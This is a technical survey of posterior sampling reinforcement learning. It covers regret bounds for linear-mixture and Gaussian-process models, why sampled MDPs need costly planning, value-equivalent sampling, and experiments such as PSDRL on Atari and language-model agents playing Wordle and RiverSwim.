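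Osband and Van Roy also describe UCRL-Eluder, an optimistic algorithm that uses the confidence sets to choose actions. Its regret bound is similar to PSRL's but holds with high probability for every MDP in the class. The algorithm requires finding the most favourable MDP in the confidence sets, which is generally intractable even with a planner that can solve any single MDP.

They left open whether their analysis extends to environments that never reset. *Dimensional regret without resets*, a forum post, derives such a bound for PSRL in finite MDPs where no mistake does lasting harm. The bound contains an additional dimension, the number of independent directions in which the transition probabilities at a single state-action pair can vary. This number is exponentially large for a system of many cells that all change at once, like the machines on the production line. According to the post,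 splitting each time step into a series of smaller steps, each determining one cell's next condition, can make the bound useful again.

The theorem also assumes exact draws from the posterior and an optimal policy for each sampled MDP. Regret counts only the reward lost in the environment, so the bound does not depend on how long the agent computes between episodes. For linear-quadratic systems without limits on states or actions, standard equations give the optimal policy directly. Other continuous systems may require a planner that divides the state space into cells. On the five-variable grid with 3.2 million cells, ordinary backward planning would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ multiplications per episode. A small number of parameters can therefore reduce the experience the agent needs without making planning easier. Osband and Van Roy suggested looking for similar bounds for model-free methods,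 which might avoid this planning problem.

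## Linear and Gaussian process models since 2014

The 2014 theorem covers very general classes of models, but its bound contains a Lipschitz constant L that may grow exponentially with the horizon, and it excludes some common priors. Later work has focused on particular classes, which allow more specific results about both L and the priors.

### Mixtures of known transition models

Suppose a shop has two simulators of how its stock changes overnight, one for quiet weeks and one for busy weeks, and the true transition probabilities are a weighted average of the two with unknown weights. This is a *linear-mixture MDP*. In general,

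Pₕ(s′ | s, a) = θₕ,₁ · φ₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θₕ,d · φ_d(s′ | s, a).

The agent knows the functions φ and must learn d parameters θ for each step h. The number of states can be infinite. The vehicle with 48 coefficients does not fit this model, because its coefficients shift the distribution of the next position instead of reweighting known distributions.

For planning, only the expected value of the next state matters. If tomorrow's stock is worth 8 on average under the quiet simulator and 4 under the busy one, true weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give an expected value of 5.2. An agent that samples weights of 0.5 and 0.5 expects 6, an error of 0.8. In symbols, the error is

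⟨θₖ − θ*, φ_V⟩,

where θₖ and θ* are the sampled and true parameters, and φ_V lists the expected next-state value under each known model. Each observed transition is a noisy measurement of ⟨θ*, φ_V⟩, so the agent faces a linear regression with d unknowns, however many states there are.

Li and Luo (2024), in *Prior-dependent analysis of posterior sampling reinforcement learning with function approximation*, prove that the Bayesian regret of PSRL in such an MDP is at most

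√( 2dH³K · Σₕ log det(I + K·Γₕ) ).

Γₕ is the covariance matrix of the parameters for step h under the prior, and I is the identity matrix. Unlike the earlier bounds, this one shrinks as the prior becomes more informative, and it is zero if the prior has no variance. With d = 10, H = 20 and independent parameters that each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound falls below the maximum possible regret after about 710,000 episodes, or after about 265,000 if the standard deviation is 0.01. For any prior on parameters of limited size, the rate is Õ(d√(H⁴K)), which improves on the 2014 theorem for this class only by a factor of √(log T).

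The proof has to deal with the fact that θₖ determines the sampled values and therefore φ_V. Li and Luo show that

(E|⟨θₖ − θ*, φ⟩|)² ≤ 2d · E[φᵀΓφ]

for any random vector φ, even one that depends on both sets of parameters. Here Γ is their covariance under the current posterior. If φ were independent of the parameters, the factor would be 2 instead of 2d. They then track how observations reduce Γ. For example, if a single parameter has variance 0.04 and the agent measures it with a noise variance of 0.12, the expected variance afterwards is at most 0.03. This is the value for a normal prior and normal noise, but the inequality needs neither.

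Li and Luo assume that the parameters for different steps are independent. This excludes environments where the same unknown rules apply at every step, so learning the rules for one step would reveal them for the others.

### Controlling the sampled values

Goo and Hong removed the independence assumption and improved the rate to Õ(d√(H³K)), the minimax rate for linear mixtures whose transition rules can change between steps. Their theorem holds for any joint prior over bounded parameters, but assumes the rewards are deterministic and known to the agent.

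The state, the action and the sampled value function are all known when the agent acts, so φ_V is fixed before the next state appears. The proof uses earlier episodes to build a confidence set of parameters and measures how much ⟨θ, φ_V⟩ can differ between two members of the set. By the posterior sampling identity, the set contains the sampled parameters with the same probability as the true ones.

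After division by H, so that values lie between 0 and 1, the disagreements at one step of the episode add up over K episodes to at most order

d · √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²),

where σₖ² is the variance of the next state's scaled value. If every variance were of order 1, this would be d√K. Multiplying by H to undo the scaling and by H for the number of steps would give d√(H⁴K), the rate of Li and Luo.

As in the tabular proof, the variances cannot all be that large. The difficulty is that each variance combines next states from the true MDP with values from the sampled one. Proofs for optimistic algorithms can use the fact that their values are too high, which sampled values need not be. Goo and Hong instead use the Bellman recursion to show that the unscaled variances add up to at most

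2H²K + 2HW,

where W is the total transition error that the proof is trying to bound. The crude estimate would be H³K. The proof then solves for W as in the tabular case.

For 20-step episodes, the √H improvement is a factor of about 4.5, which the omitted logarithms can easily outweigh. With d = 10, H = 20, a million episodes and all constants set to one, the fourth-power logarithm in Goo and Hong's bound is about 190,000, while the constant and logarithm in Li and Luo's bound come to about 5. Li and Luo's bound is therefore smaller at any realistic horizon when the parameters for different steps are independent.

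### Gaussian processes and information gain

An engineer may not have a list of candidate models and may know only that similar inputs have similar effects. A *Gaussian process* (GP) turns this knowledge into a prior over functions. The outputs at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and a *kernel* k(x, y) gives the covariance between the outputs at x and y. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

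k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2ℓ²).

With ℓ = 1 metre, outputs at points half a metre apart have a correlation of 0.88, and those three metres apart have a correlation of 0.01. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, one observation reduces the variance from 1 to 0.23 at a point half a metre away and leaves it almost unchanged at three metres. Matérn kernels describe rougher functions, and a smaller value of the parameter ν makes them rougher. A linear kernel gives ordinary Bayesian linear regression.

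To run PSRL with a GP prior, the agent draws a function for each state variable from the posterior and plans as if these functions were the true dynamics. The number of parameters no longer measures how much the agent has to learn, because most kernels correspond to infinitely many. *Information gain* takes its place:

½ · log det(I + C/σ²),

where C contains the kernel values for all pairs of observed inputs and σ² is the noise variance. This is the amount of information that the observations provide about the function. If the prior and noise variances are both 1, a hundred observations at the same input provide ½ · log 101 ≈ 2.3 units, and a hundred at widely separated inputs provide about 35. The posterior variances along the agent's path add up to at most a constant times the information gain, so the errors, which are of the order of the standard deviations, add up to order √(gain · T).

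The *maximum information gain* γ is the largest gain that any T inputs can provide. With d input variables in a bounded region, it is of order d · log T for a linear kernel, (log T)^d for a squared exponential kernel and T^(d/(2ν+d)) for a Matérn kernel, up to further logarithmic factors.

Chowdhury and Gopalan (2018), in *Online Learning in Kernelized Markov Decision Processes*, used γ to bound the regret of PSRL. For short episodes, the bound is

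Õ( (γ_R + E[L] · γ_P) · √T ),

with one information gain for the rewards and one for the transitions. They argued that the dimensions in the 2014 theorem can be infinite for such function classes. However, Flynn and colleagues cite a later result that the eluder dimension at a fixed precision is of about the same order as γ, so the two theorems give similar rates.

γ is easy to calculate for kernels built from simpler ones. For example, if the reward is the sum of a function of three state variables and a function of two controls, each with a squared exponential kernel, the gain is of order (log T)³ instead of (log T)⁵. At a million steps, that is about 2,600 instead of 500,000.

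Chowdhury and Gopalan kept the Lipschitz constant L, so for linear-quadratic systems they recovered the 2014 bound, which may depend exponentially on the horizon.

### How noise hides small errors

Fan and Ming replaced L with an explicit factor that grows only linearly with H. The L1 distance between two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ is at most about 0.8/σ times the distance between their means. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no future value exceeds H, so an error of size Δ in the predicted next state changes the expected future value by at most 0.8 · HΔ/σ.

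In the earlier example of a system that doubles small differences, an error of one millionth changed the expected reward by 0.26 over 20 steps. If rewards are bounded and σ is 0.1, the change is at most 0.00016. The system still magnifies the error, but it also magnifies the noise, which hides the error. The bound contains a factor of 1/σ, so it weakens as the noise decreases, and the argument fails for deterministic systems.

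For linear rewards and transitions with normal priors on the coefficients, Fan and Ming obtained a Bayesian regret of Õ(H^(3/2)·d·√T), where d is the number of state and action variables. The posterior stays the same throughout an episode, so the proof uses the largest variance in that episode for all H steps. The proof also requires bounded rewards, which conflicts somewhat with the normal prior on the reward coefficients, since that prior allows rewards of any size.

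If rewards and transitions are linear in known features of the state and action, the number of features replaces d in the regret bound. Fan and Ming's algorithm, MPC-PSRL, takes its features from the last hidden layer of a neural network and samples their coefficients from a Bayesian linear regression at the start of each episode. At every step it plans 20 to 30 steps ahead in the sampled model and takes the first action of the plan. It retrains the network after each episode, which changes the features, so the theorem, which assumes fixed features, does not strictly apply.

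The experiments compared MPC-PSRL with PETS and MBPO, two model-based methods that represent uncertainty with an ensemble of neural networks. PETS needs to know the reward function. In the harder tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target or push an object, with 17 or 20 state variables, seven controls and 150 steps per episode. The table gives the average number of episodes before performance levelled off.

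| Task | MPC-PSRL | PETS | MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching, known rewards | 20.2 | 26.2 | 34.6 |
| Pushing, known rewards | 146.6 | 193.4 | 209.4 |
| Reaching, unknown rewards | 29.8 | – | 54.2 |
| Pushing, unknown rewards | 151.6 | – | 225.0 |

Model-free methods needed around 1,000 episodes on both tasks. The comparison with PETS is the most informative for posterior sampling because both algorithms plan the same way and differ mainly in how they represent uncertainty. The learning curves average only five trials per task.

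### Deterministic transitions and correlated outputs

Fan and Ming modelled each state variable separately. Bayrooti, Prorok and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Thompson Sampling for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, put a single joint GP prior on the reward and all state variables. The agent can then use an observation of one output to predict another, so it has less to learn when outputs are correlated. For example, if two outputs are always equal and the prior and noise variances are both 1, a hundred observations of both at the same input provide about 2.7 nats of information, compared with 4.6 if the outputs were independent.

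They prove a regret bound of Õ(√(Tγ)) for deterministic transitions. The value of the next state is a function of a GP but is not itself a GP, so they approximate it using the slope and curvature of the value function. The theorem assumes that value functions are twice differentiable, with bounded slope and curvature. This is a strong assumption, because a value function often has a kink where the best action changes. The horizon H does not appear separately in the bound, but the bound is roughly proportional to the largest slope. That slope can grow exponentially with H in a system that doubles small differences at each step, because deterministic transitions have no noise to smooth the value function.

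Bayrooti and colleagues contrast this high-probability result with bounds on average regret. But the probability is partly over environments drawn from the GP, so the theorem does not guarantee low regret in every MDP.

In their main experiment, they drew 200 environments with two state variables and one control from the agent's prior and ran 1,000 episodes of 20 steps in each. Regret was lowest with the squared exponential kernel and highest with the roughest Matérn kernel, as the bound predicts. The order reversed in two navigation tasks where the agent received 1 near a target and lost 0.01 everywhere else. This reward changes abruptly, which is very unlikely under the squared exponential kernel. A smoother kernel gives a better bound, but only if the environment is as smooth as the prior assumes.

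### Unbounded states and gaps in earlier proofs

Flynn and colleagues (2026) found several problems in earlier work on PSRL with GPs. One is that Chowdhury and Gopalan assumed a bounded state space, but normal noise can carry the state arbitrarily far. In an unbounded space, one can always choose the next input far from all the earlier ones, so for squared exponential and Matérn kernels the maximum information gain γ grows in proportion to T. A regret bound of √(γT) is then linear in T, and therefore vacuous.

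To solve this, Flynn and colleagues show that the agent is very unlikely to travel far. The first state has a normal distribution around the origin. If the current state lies within distance R of the origin, the next state is a GP's value somewhere in that ball, plus noise. The GP's largest value over the ball grows only like √(log R), so the possible distance increases very slowly from step to step. With probability at least 1 − 2/T, all states stay within a radius of order √(d · log T), where d is the number of state and action variables. Because the constants are large, the radius is about 1,350 for four variables, a million steps and a prior variance of 1, although a typical state is only one or two units from the origin.

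Another gap is in Fan and Ming's proof, which treats the true dynamics at each visited input as normally distributed given the data from earlier episodes. But the dynamics also influence which inputs the agent visits. Suppose a robot reaches a ledge only if its motors are stronger than expected. Its arrival is evidence about the motors, so the prediction error on the ledge no longer has the distribution that the earlier data imply. Flynn and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the error at every point of a fine grid at once, so the bound holds whichever points the agent visits.

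Earlier proofs also restricted the prior or gave poor rates. Those based on confidence sets require functions of limited roughness, and their bounds are proportional to γ instead of √γ. Chowdhury and Gopalan also have a theorem for GP priors, but it requires a kernel that is four times differentiable, and its bound contains a factor that is exponential in an information gain. Flynn and colleagues work directly with the posterior GP and control the error between grid points by *chaining*, which adds up the changes between successively finer grids. This works for any bounded kernel that satisfies a weak continuity condition, including all Matérn kernels. The resulting Bayesian regret is

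O( H · √(d · γ_T · T · log T) ),

where γ_T is the *expected* information gain, averaged over the data that the agent actually collects. It never exceeds the maximum within the same radius.

The table shows what the square root is worth with four state and action variables, ignoring constants, logarithms and H.

| Kernel | Bound of γ√T | Bound of √(γT) |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 1/2 | T^1.30 | T^0.90 |
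| Matérn, ν = 3/2 | T^1.07 | T^0.79 |
| Matérn, ν = 5/2 | T^0.94 | T^0.72 |

A bound with an exponent above 1 is useless because regret cannot grow faster than T. For the squared exponential kernel, both bounds are of order √T up to logarithms. With γ = (log T)⁴, however, the first bound falls below T only after about 200 billion steps, and the second after about 5,500.

Flynn and colleagues tested these rates on a navigation task with two state variables, two controls and a known reward. They ran 100 episodes of 20 steps with 20 random seeds for each of four kernels. Smoother kernels led to lower regret. Regret grew at close to the predicted rates, and roughly in proportion to H. It is not known whether √(γT) is the best possible rate.

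The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded and that the agent knows the reward function. It does not cover linear kernels, because their variance grows without limit away from the origin and the state could then grow exponentially during an episode, so it does not repair Fan and Ming's result for linear dynamics. Flynn and colleagues expect that a result for linear dynamics would require restricting the agent to policies that keep the system stable.

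### Regret per unit of information

The GP proofs measure information about the dynamics. An information-theoretic proof can choose any *learning target* Z, such as the optimal policy, and compare regret with what each episode reveals about Z. Let Iₖ be the information about Z that the agent expects from episode k, and suppose the information ratio never exceeds ρ. The squared expected regret of episode k is then at most ρ · Iₖ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the total by

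√( K · ρ · (I₁ + … + I_K) ) ≤ √( K · ρ · entropy of Z ).

The last step holds because the agent cannot gain more information about Z than its initial uncertainty, measured by the entropy of Z. For 1,000 equally likely targets, the entropy is log 1,000 ≈ 6.9. With continuous parameters the entropy can be infinite, so the target may have to be a coarser *surrogate environment* that does not distinguish between MDPs with nearly the same values.

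Lu and Van Roy used this approach in *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019). According to Li and Luo, Lu and Van Roy's tabular analysis requires independent Dirichlet priors. Hao and Lattimore claimed a regret rate for PSRL based on surrogate environments in *Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Goo and Hong report that Moradipari and colleagues found an error in the proof of this construction and corrected it in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

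Moradipari and colleagues prove a bound of Õ(λH√(SAK)) + T₀ for tabular MDPs, where λ depends on how widely values vary under the prior and is at most H + 1. With a favourable prior, λ can be below √H, which makes the first term smaller than the minimax rate of √(SAH³K). In the worst case, the first term is larger than that rate by a factor of √H. The theorem requires independence between steps and a posterior that converges to the truth, and the constant T₀ can be large.

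In the Alignment Forum post *Entropic Regret I* (2018), Vanessa Kosoy derives a related bound for deterministic MDPs without resets. The bound depends on the entropy of the prior instead of the number of hypotheses.

The table compares the bounds for linear and GP models, with logarithms omitted and T = HK.

| Model class | Source | Main assumptions | Regret | What d or γ measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
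| Linear mixture | Li and Luo | Independent parameters at each step, known rewards | H^(3/2)·d·√T | d: unknown parameters per step |
| Linear mixture | Goo and Hong | Any joint prior, known deterministic rewards | H·d·√T | d: unknown parameters per step |
| Functions of limited roughness under a kernel | Chowdhury and Gopalan | Bounded states, Lipschitz future values, short episodes | (γ_R + E[L]·γ_P)·√T | γ: maximum information gain |
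| Linear in the inputs or in fixed features | Fan and Ming | Normal noise, bounded rewards; gap in the proof | H^(3/2)·d·√T | d: state and action variables, or features |
| Joint GP for rewards and transitions | Bayrooti and colleagues | Deterministic transitions, smooth value functions | √(γT) | γ: maximum information gain for all outputs together |
| Separate GP for each state variable | Flynn and colleagues | Normal noise, known bounded rewards, bounded kernel | H·√(dγT) | d: state and action variables; γ: expected information gain |

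## Why a posterior over MDPs does not combine easily with value-function generalisation

The regret bounds for linear and Gaussian process models all assume that the agent can compute the best policy for any MDP it draws. In their paper on randomised value functions, Osband and colleagues identified this as a practical weakness. PSRL, they wrote, "does not accommodate value function generalization without MDP planning". *Value-function generalisation* means estimating the values of unvisited states from visited ones, using a function with adjustable parameters. The claim rests on four premises:

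1. PSRL's posterior describes rewards and transitions.
2. A draw from this posterior becomes a policy only through planning.
3. Planning in a large MDP can be intractable even when only a few parameters are unknown.
4. An agent can learn a parameterised value function without a model, but then it has no MDP to sample.

The first two premises describe the algorithm, so any dispute is about how much computation planning takes and how far a learned value function can replace planning.

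### Planning with one unknown parameter

Suppose a courier has 60 parcels to deliver, and each customer is at home with the same unknown probability p. If nobody answers, the courier must return later. A hundred visits are enough to estimate p with a standard error of about 0.05, so p is easy to learn. But the best next stop depends on where the courier is and which parcels are left, which gives 60 × 2⁶⁰ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁹ states. Backward planning computes a value for each state, and a PSRL agent has to repeat the calculation whenever it draws a new p.

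PSRL has to solve only one MDP per episode, but in the courier's problem solving even one is infeasible. Chowdhury and Gopalan also note that optimal planning may be intractable for a single given MDP.

This explains why researchers have described the same algorithm in opposite ways. Osband and Van Roy called PSRL "simple and computationally efficient" when they presented their dimension-based bound in 2014. But the paper on randomised value functions describes model-based algorithms that generalise, including those in two of Osband and Van Roy's papers, as computationally intractable. Both descriptions can be right because the 2014 theorem takes the sampled MDP's optimal policy as given.

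Amin and colleagues go further and limit PSRL to finite states and actions. This limit is too strict for regret analysis, since several of the bounds cover continuous states, but it fairly describes where exact planning is usually possible, apart from special cases such as linear-quadratic systems.

### Learning values without a model

The *optimal action value* Q*ₕ(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s at step h and acting optimally afterwards. An agent can avoid planning by assuming that this value is a weighted sum of d known features:

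Q*ₕ(s, a) = θₕ,₁ · φ₁(s, a) + … + θₕ,d · φ_d(s, a)

The courier's features might include the number of parcels left and the distance to the nearest one. *Least-squares value iteration* learns the weights θ by working backwards from the last step. For each recorded transition, it adds the observed reward to the highest estimated action value in the next state. It then fits the weights to these sums by linear regression, without estimating transition probabilities. With 50 features, 10 actions, 20 steps and 10,000 recorded episodes, this takes about 600 million multiplications regardless of the number of states, whereas backward planning on the earlier five-variable grid would take 2 × 10¹⁵.

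Fitting a value function gives a single estimate of the weights, so PSRL has no distribution over them to sample from. *Randomised value functions* address this by sampling the weights. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) presents this as a tractable approach that is not generally Bayes-optimal. An agent would not need this substitute if it could convert its posterior over MDPs directly into a posterior over the weights, but that conversion is difficult even in very small problems.

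### From a posterior over MDPs to a posterior over values

Every prior over MDPs implies a distribution over optimal values. In the gate example, the path is worth v = p₁p₂, and under the uniform priors v has the density −ln v. After an attempt in which gate 1 opens and gate 2 stays shut, the density becomes 4(1 − v + v · ln v), which has a different form. The value of the best policy is the larger of v and 0.3, so its distribution has a point mass at 0.3, with probability 66% before the attempt and 71% afterwards.

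In a larger MDP, each optimal value is a maximum over actions, and each action's value is a sum of products of uncertain quantities. The values of different states also depend on each other, because the paths from them overlap. There is usually no practical formula for the resulting distribution. The agent can still sample from it by drawing an MDP and planning, but this is PSRL and requires the same planning computation. Amin and colleagues point out that a distribution over value functions can be as complex to represent as one over transition models.

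A prior over MDPs may also contradict what the agent knows about values. Suppose the features imply that two states always have the same optimal value. Under independent Dirichlet priors, the set of MDPs where this holds generally has probability zero, so every MDP the agent draws will violate it. To remove the violating MDPs from the prior, the agent would again have to plan, this time to compute their optimal values.

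### Two MDPs with the same optimal values

The agent could instead start with a prior over the weights and update it by Bayes' rule. This requires a *likelihood*, the probability of each possible observation given the weights. An MDP provides one because it specifies the probability of every transition, but a value function does not.

For example, a cheesemaker can sell a cheese now for 0.4 or let it mature and sell it at the next step. A matured cheese turns out poor, average or good, and the table shows three possible maturing processes.

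| Matured cheese | Price | Process A | Process B | Process C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Good | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Expected price | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The MDPs for processes A and B have identical optimal values but completely different transition probabilities. The value function is linear in two features. One is the price of an immediate sale, and the other is 1 for maturing and 0 for selling. The first feature's weight is known to be 1, so the only unknown is the second feature's weight, w. It is 0.5 under A and B and 0.75 under C.

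Suppose the cheesemaker considers w = 0.5 and w = 0.75 equally likely, and the first matured cheese is good. The right conclusion depends on what w = 0.5 stands for:

- If it stands for process A, a good cheese was impossible, so w must be 0.75.
- If it stands for process B, a good cheese has probability ½ under both values of w, so the probability of w = 0.75 stays at ½.
- If A and B are equally likely given w = 0.5, the probability of w = 0.75 rises to ⅔.

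The features, the prior on w and the observation are the same in all three cases. To update the belief about w, the cheesemaker also needs a prior over the maturing processes, which amounts to a prior over MDPs.

The process also determines how quickly the belief should narrow. The average price of 25 matured cheeses estimates w with a standard error of 0.1 under B and no error under A. An agent that estimates w by regression has to assume a noise level, and any single level is wrong for at least one of the two processes.

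*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025), which studies learning from human feedback, puts a posterior on value functions. This requires defining a likelihood for them separately, and the paper assumes for simplicity that the transition probabilities are available.

### How planning errors add to regret

An agent can also keep the posterior over MDPs and plan approximately, but its planning errors then add to the regret bound. The theorem for factored MDPs and Chowdhury and Gopalan's analysis both allow an error of √(H/k) in episode k. With 20-step episodes, this is about 4.5 in the first episode and 0.045 in episode 10,000. A planner that always loses 0.1 stays within the allowance only until episode 2,000. After that, its errors still add 0.1 per episode, so the regret bound grows in proportion to the number of episodes, K. A method that plans with a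 learned value function therefore needs both accurate posterior draws and a planning error that shrinks over time.

### A value network inside a sampled model

*Posterior Sampling for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sasso, Conserva and Rauber, 2023) uses a neural network for the planning step. Its algorithm, PSDRL, learns to play Atari video games from screen images. PSDRL compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and trains a network to predict the next latent state and the reward. As in MPC-PSRL, the posterior comes from Bayesian linear regression and covers only the weights in the network's last layer. At fixed intervals, the agent draws new last-layer weights from this posterior to get a sampled model of the game.

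Sasso and colleagues consider it infeasible to find the best policy for such a model. PSDRL instead trains a second network, the value network, on states from past play. For each state, the sampled model predicts the reward and next state that would follow each action. Training then moves the state's estimated value towards the highest sum, across actions, of the predicted reward and the discounted value of the next state.

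PSDRL keeps the value network when it draws a new model, so it does not have to plan from scratch, but the network still reflects earlier draws. In the gate example, suppose the gates open with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4 in the previous draw and 0.8 and 0.6 in the new one. The path is now worth 0.48, but an agent that relied on its old value of 0.2 would choose the safe option. PSDRL reduces this bias by looking one step ahead in the new model. It would multiply the new probability for gate 1 by the old value of reaching gate 2, which gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, just enough for the agent to choose the path.

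Sasso and colleagues tested PSDRL on 55 games, with a million steps and three runs per game. They compared it with DreamerV2, then a leading model-based algorithm, and with two algorithms that sample value functions. A score of 0% corresponds to random play, and 100% to a professional player or the human world record. The scores are averages over the whole training period.

| Score over 55 games | PSDRL | DreamerV2 | Bootstrapped DQN with randomised priors | Successor Uncertainties |
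|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, relative to a professional | 23% | 18% | 7% | 0% |
| Mean, relative to a professional | 58% | 100% | 0% | 21% |
| Mean, relative to the world record | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |

PSDRL did much better than the algorithms that sample value functions and was competitive with DreamerV2. The mean score relative to a professional is the least reliable of the three measures, because a few games can dominate it. For instance, almost all of Successor Uncertainties' lead over Bootstrapped DQN on this measure came from a single game.

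Further experiments on individual games showed that PSDRL benefited from both sampling and keeping its value network between draws. In Freeway, where rewards are rare, PSDRL quickly found the best policy. A version that explored with random actions either learned much more slowly or settled on a worse policy, depending on how fast it reduced the randomness. Starting with a new value network after each draw also made learning less efficient, even with four times as many training iterations and about 60% more total computation.

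PSRL's regret bounds do not carry over to PSDRL, because PSDRL's posterior ignores most of the uncertainty about the model and nobody has bounded the planning error of its value network. The algorithm also assumes a deterministic environment, and Sasso and colleagues left a theoretical analysis to future work. PSDRL is consistent with the original claim, because its value function generalises across states but training that function still requires planning in each sampled model.

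*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) combines a posterior over transition models with a learned value function for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. It proves convergence results for finite sets of states, actions and models. Its method maximises the average return over the posterior, whereas PSRL plans for a single draw from the posterior. In the gate example, the 2026 method would always play safe, like the greedy agent. This is sensible for an agent that cannot collect more data, but the convergence results do not imply a bound on regret during exploration.

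### Modelling only what matters for value

Processes A and B lead to the same decision, so the cheesemaker does not need to tell them apart. Grimm and colleagues generalised this idea in 2020. They call two models *value-equivalent* if the Bellman recursion gives the same result under both for every policy and value function in a chosen set. A and B are equivalent when the three kinds of cheese are worth 0, 0.5 and 1. If average cheese became worthless, maturing would be worth 0 under A and 0.5 under B, so they would no longer be equivalent. When the set contains all policies and all value functions, no other model is value-equivalent to the true one, but smaller sets allow more models to be.

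Arumugam and Van Roy (2022), in *Deciding What to Model*, used this idea to reduce what a posterior sampling agent has to learn. Their algorithm, value-equivalent sampling for reinforcement learning (VSRL), repeats four steps in each episode:

1. It finds a rule for simplifying MDPs that preserves as little information about the true MDP as possible while keeping the expected squared error in values below a limit D.
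2. It draws an MDP from the posterior.
3. It applies the rule to obtain a simplified MDP.
4. It computes the best policy for the simplified MDP and follows it.

PSRL's policy is the same for A and B, so it does not explore only to distinguish them. But it does keep exploring differences that matter only slightly. Arumugam and Van Roy describe an environment of many MDPs that run in parallel, where the n-th contributes a reward of at most 1/n per step. PSRL tries to learn all of them, while VSRL can ignore those with small rewards. The reward lost by ignoring them depends on how quickly the limits fall. With 1,000 MDPs, those after the tenth can together contribute up to 61% of the maximum total. If the limits were 1/n², they could contribute at most 6%.

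When the rule measures errors in optimal action values, the Bayesian regret of VSRL is at most

√(ρ · K · I) + 2K(H + 1)√D,

where I is the amount of information about the true MDP that the simplified one preserves, and ρ is an upper bound on the information ratio. With H = 20 and D = 0.0001, the second term allows a permanent loss of 0.42 per episode. It disappears when D = 0, and the bound for tabular MDPs is then Õ(√(ρSAHK)). If ρ were of order H², this would match the 2017 bound for PSRL. However, Arumugam and Van Roy assume that a suitable ρ exists and leave the proof to future work, so the guarantee is conditional. It also assumes exact planning.

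VSRL can reduce how much the agent has to learn without making planning any easier. Arumugam and Van Roy list three barriers to practical use, which are representing the agent's uncertainty, computing the simplification rule, and planning. They also outline an extension, with a conjectured regret bound, that groups the original states into Z abstract ones. With Z = 100, 10 actions and 20 steps, backward planning in the simplified MDP would take only two million multiplications. But the rule compares the simplified MDP's optimal values with those of the MDP that the agent drew, and computing the drawn MDP's values requires planning in the original state space.

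*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* describes an algorithm that computes a similar rule for bandit problems from a finite number of posterior draws. The algorithm evaluates every action in every draw. In an MDP, each "action" would be a whole policy, so evaluating every one in every draw would take even more work than planning.

DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play chess, Go and Atari games, shows that models built to predict value can work on a large scale. It plans with a learned model that is not trained to reproduce the screen images. According to Arumugam and Van Roy, however, MuZero does not represent its uncertainty about the environment, so it has no posterior to sample from.

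### Language models as sampler and planner

Arumugam and Griffiths (2025), in *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents*, assigned the steps of PSRL to three language models. The first maintains a written summary of what the agent knows and how uncertain that knowledge is. The second reads the summary and proposes a plausible environment. The third chooses the best actions for that environment. This makes PSRL usable in tasks that are hard to describe with standard probability distributions.

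One of their tests was the word game Wordle, in which the agent has six attempts to find a five-letter word. After each letter, it learns whether the letter is in the right place, elsewhere in the word or absent. A sampled environment is a candidate word, and the best plan is to enter that word, so planning is trivial. The PSRL agent had lower regret than the other language-model agents in Wordle and in a combination lock with 720 possible codes.

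Planning is harder in RiverSwim, where the larger reward lies upstream. In a version with three states and six steps, an agent built on GPT-4o had nearly linear regret, while one built on o1-mini did about as well as ordinary PSRL. With four states and 20 steps, the o1-mini agent's regret also became linear. The sampler kept assigning probability to impossible transitions, and the model that chose actions planned poorly in many episodes, even when the sampled environment was close to the true one. A conventional program could plan in this environment with 640 multiplications. Arumugam and Griffiths expected more capable models to overcome the problem. GPT-4o and o1-mini both date from 2024, so current models may well do better.

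The draws were also unreliable. In a bandit problem with five arms, their quality depended on the temperature, which controls how random a language model's output is. At a temperature of 1, the sampler often favoured the arm with the most successes so far, much like a greedy agent. At 1.2, the agent's regret over 100 steps was lower than that of ordinary Thompson sampling, although this was over only 20 runs. In a customer-service task, GPT-4o wrote the prior as a list of possible causes for a customer's problem, and the list sometimes omitted the true cause.

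Arumugam and Griffiths note that PSRL keeps a regret bound when its policies are only approximately optimal, and they hope that their language-model version is similarly robust. Such a bound covers planning error but still requires draws from the posterior, which no temperature setting guarantees. Nobody has proved a regret bound for the language-model version.

Thompson sampling would be limited even with perfect draws, because the agent only enters codes that could be correct. Once it knows one of the lock's three digits, it can test only two new digits per attempt. Arumugam and Griffiths also built an agent that weighs expected regret against the information an action provides, and it opened the lock faster.

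*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) cites these experiments in presenting PSRL as a template for language agents. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) applies a similar idea to robots, but without planning. Its agent explores by sampling prompts for a model that turns images and instructions into movements. Each prompt directly produces a policy, and a vision-language model revises the distribution of prompts based on the results. The agent samples policies much as PSRL does, but it never samples an MDP. It would match PSRL's choices only if it drew each policy with the posterior probability that the policy is optimal, and the method does not ensure this.

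## Sampling value functions instead of MDPs

An agent can also sample a value function directly, instead of sampling an MDP and planning in it. In *randomised least-squares value iteration* (RLSVI), which Zheng Wen introduced in 2014, the agent draws the weights of a value function before each episode and takes the action with the highest drawn value at every step. As in PSRL, the agent uses one draw for the whole episode.

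### One backward pass

Like ordinary least-squares value iteration, RLSVI works backwards from step H. In the version by Osband and colleagues, the agent does three things at each step h.

1. It computes a regression target for every recorded transition at step h, which is the observed reward plus the next state's highest action value under the weights it has just drawn for step h + 1. At step H the target is the reward alone.
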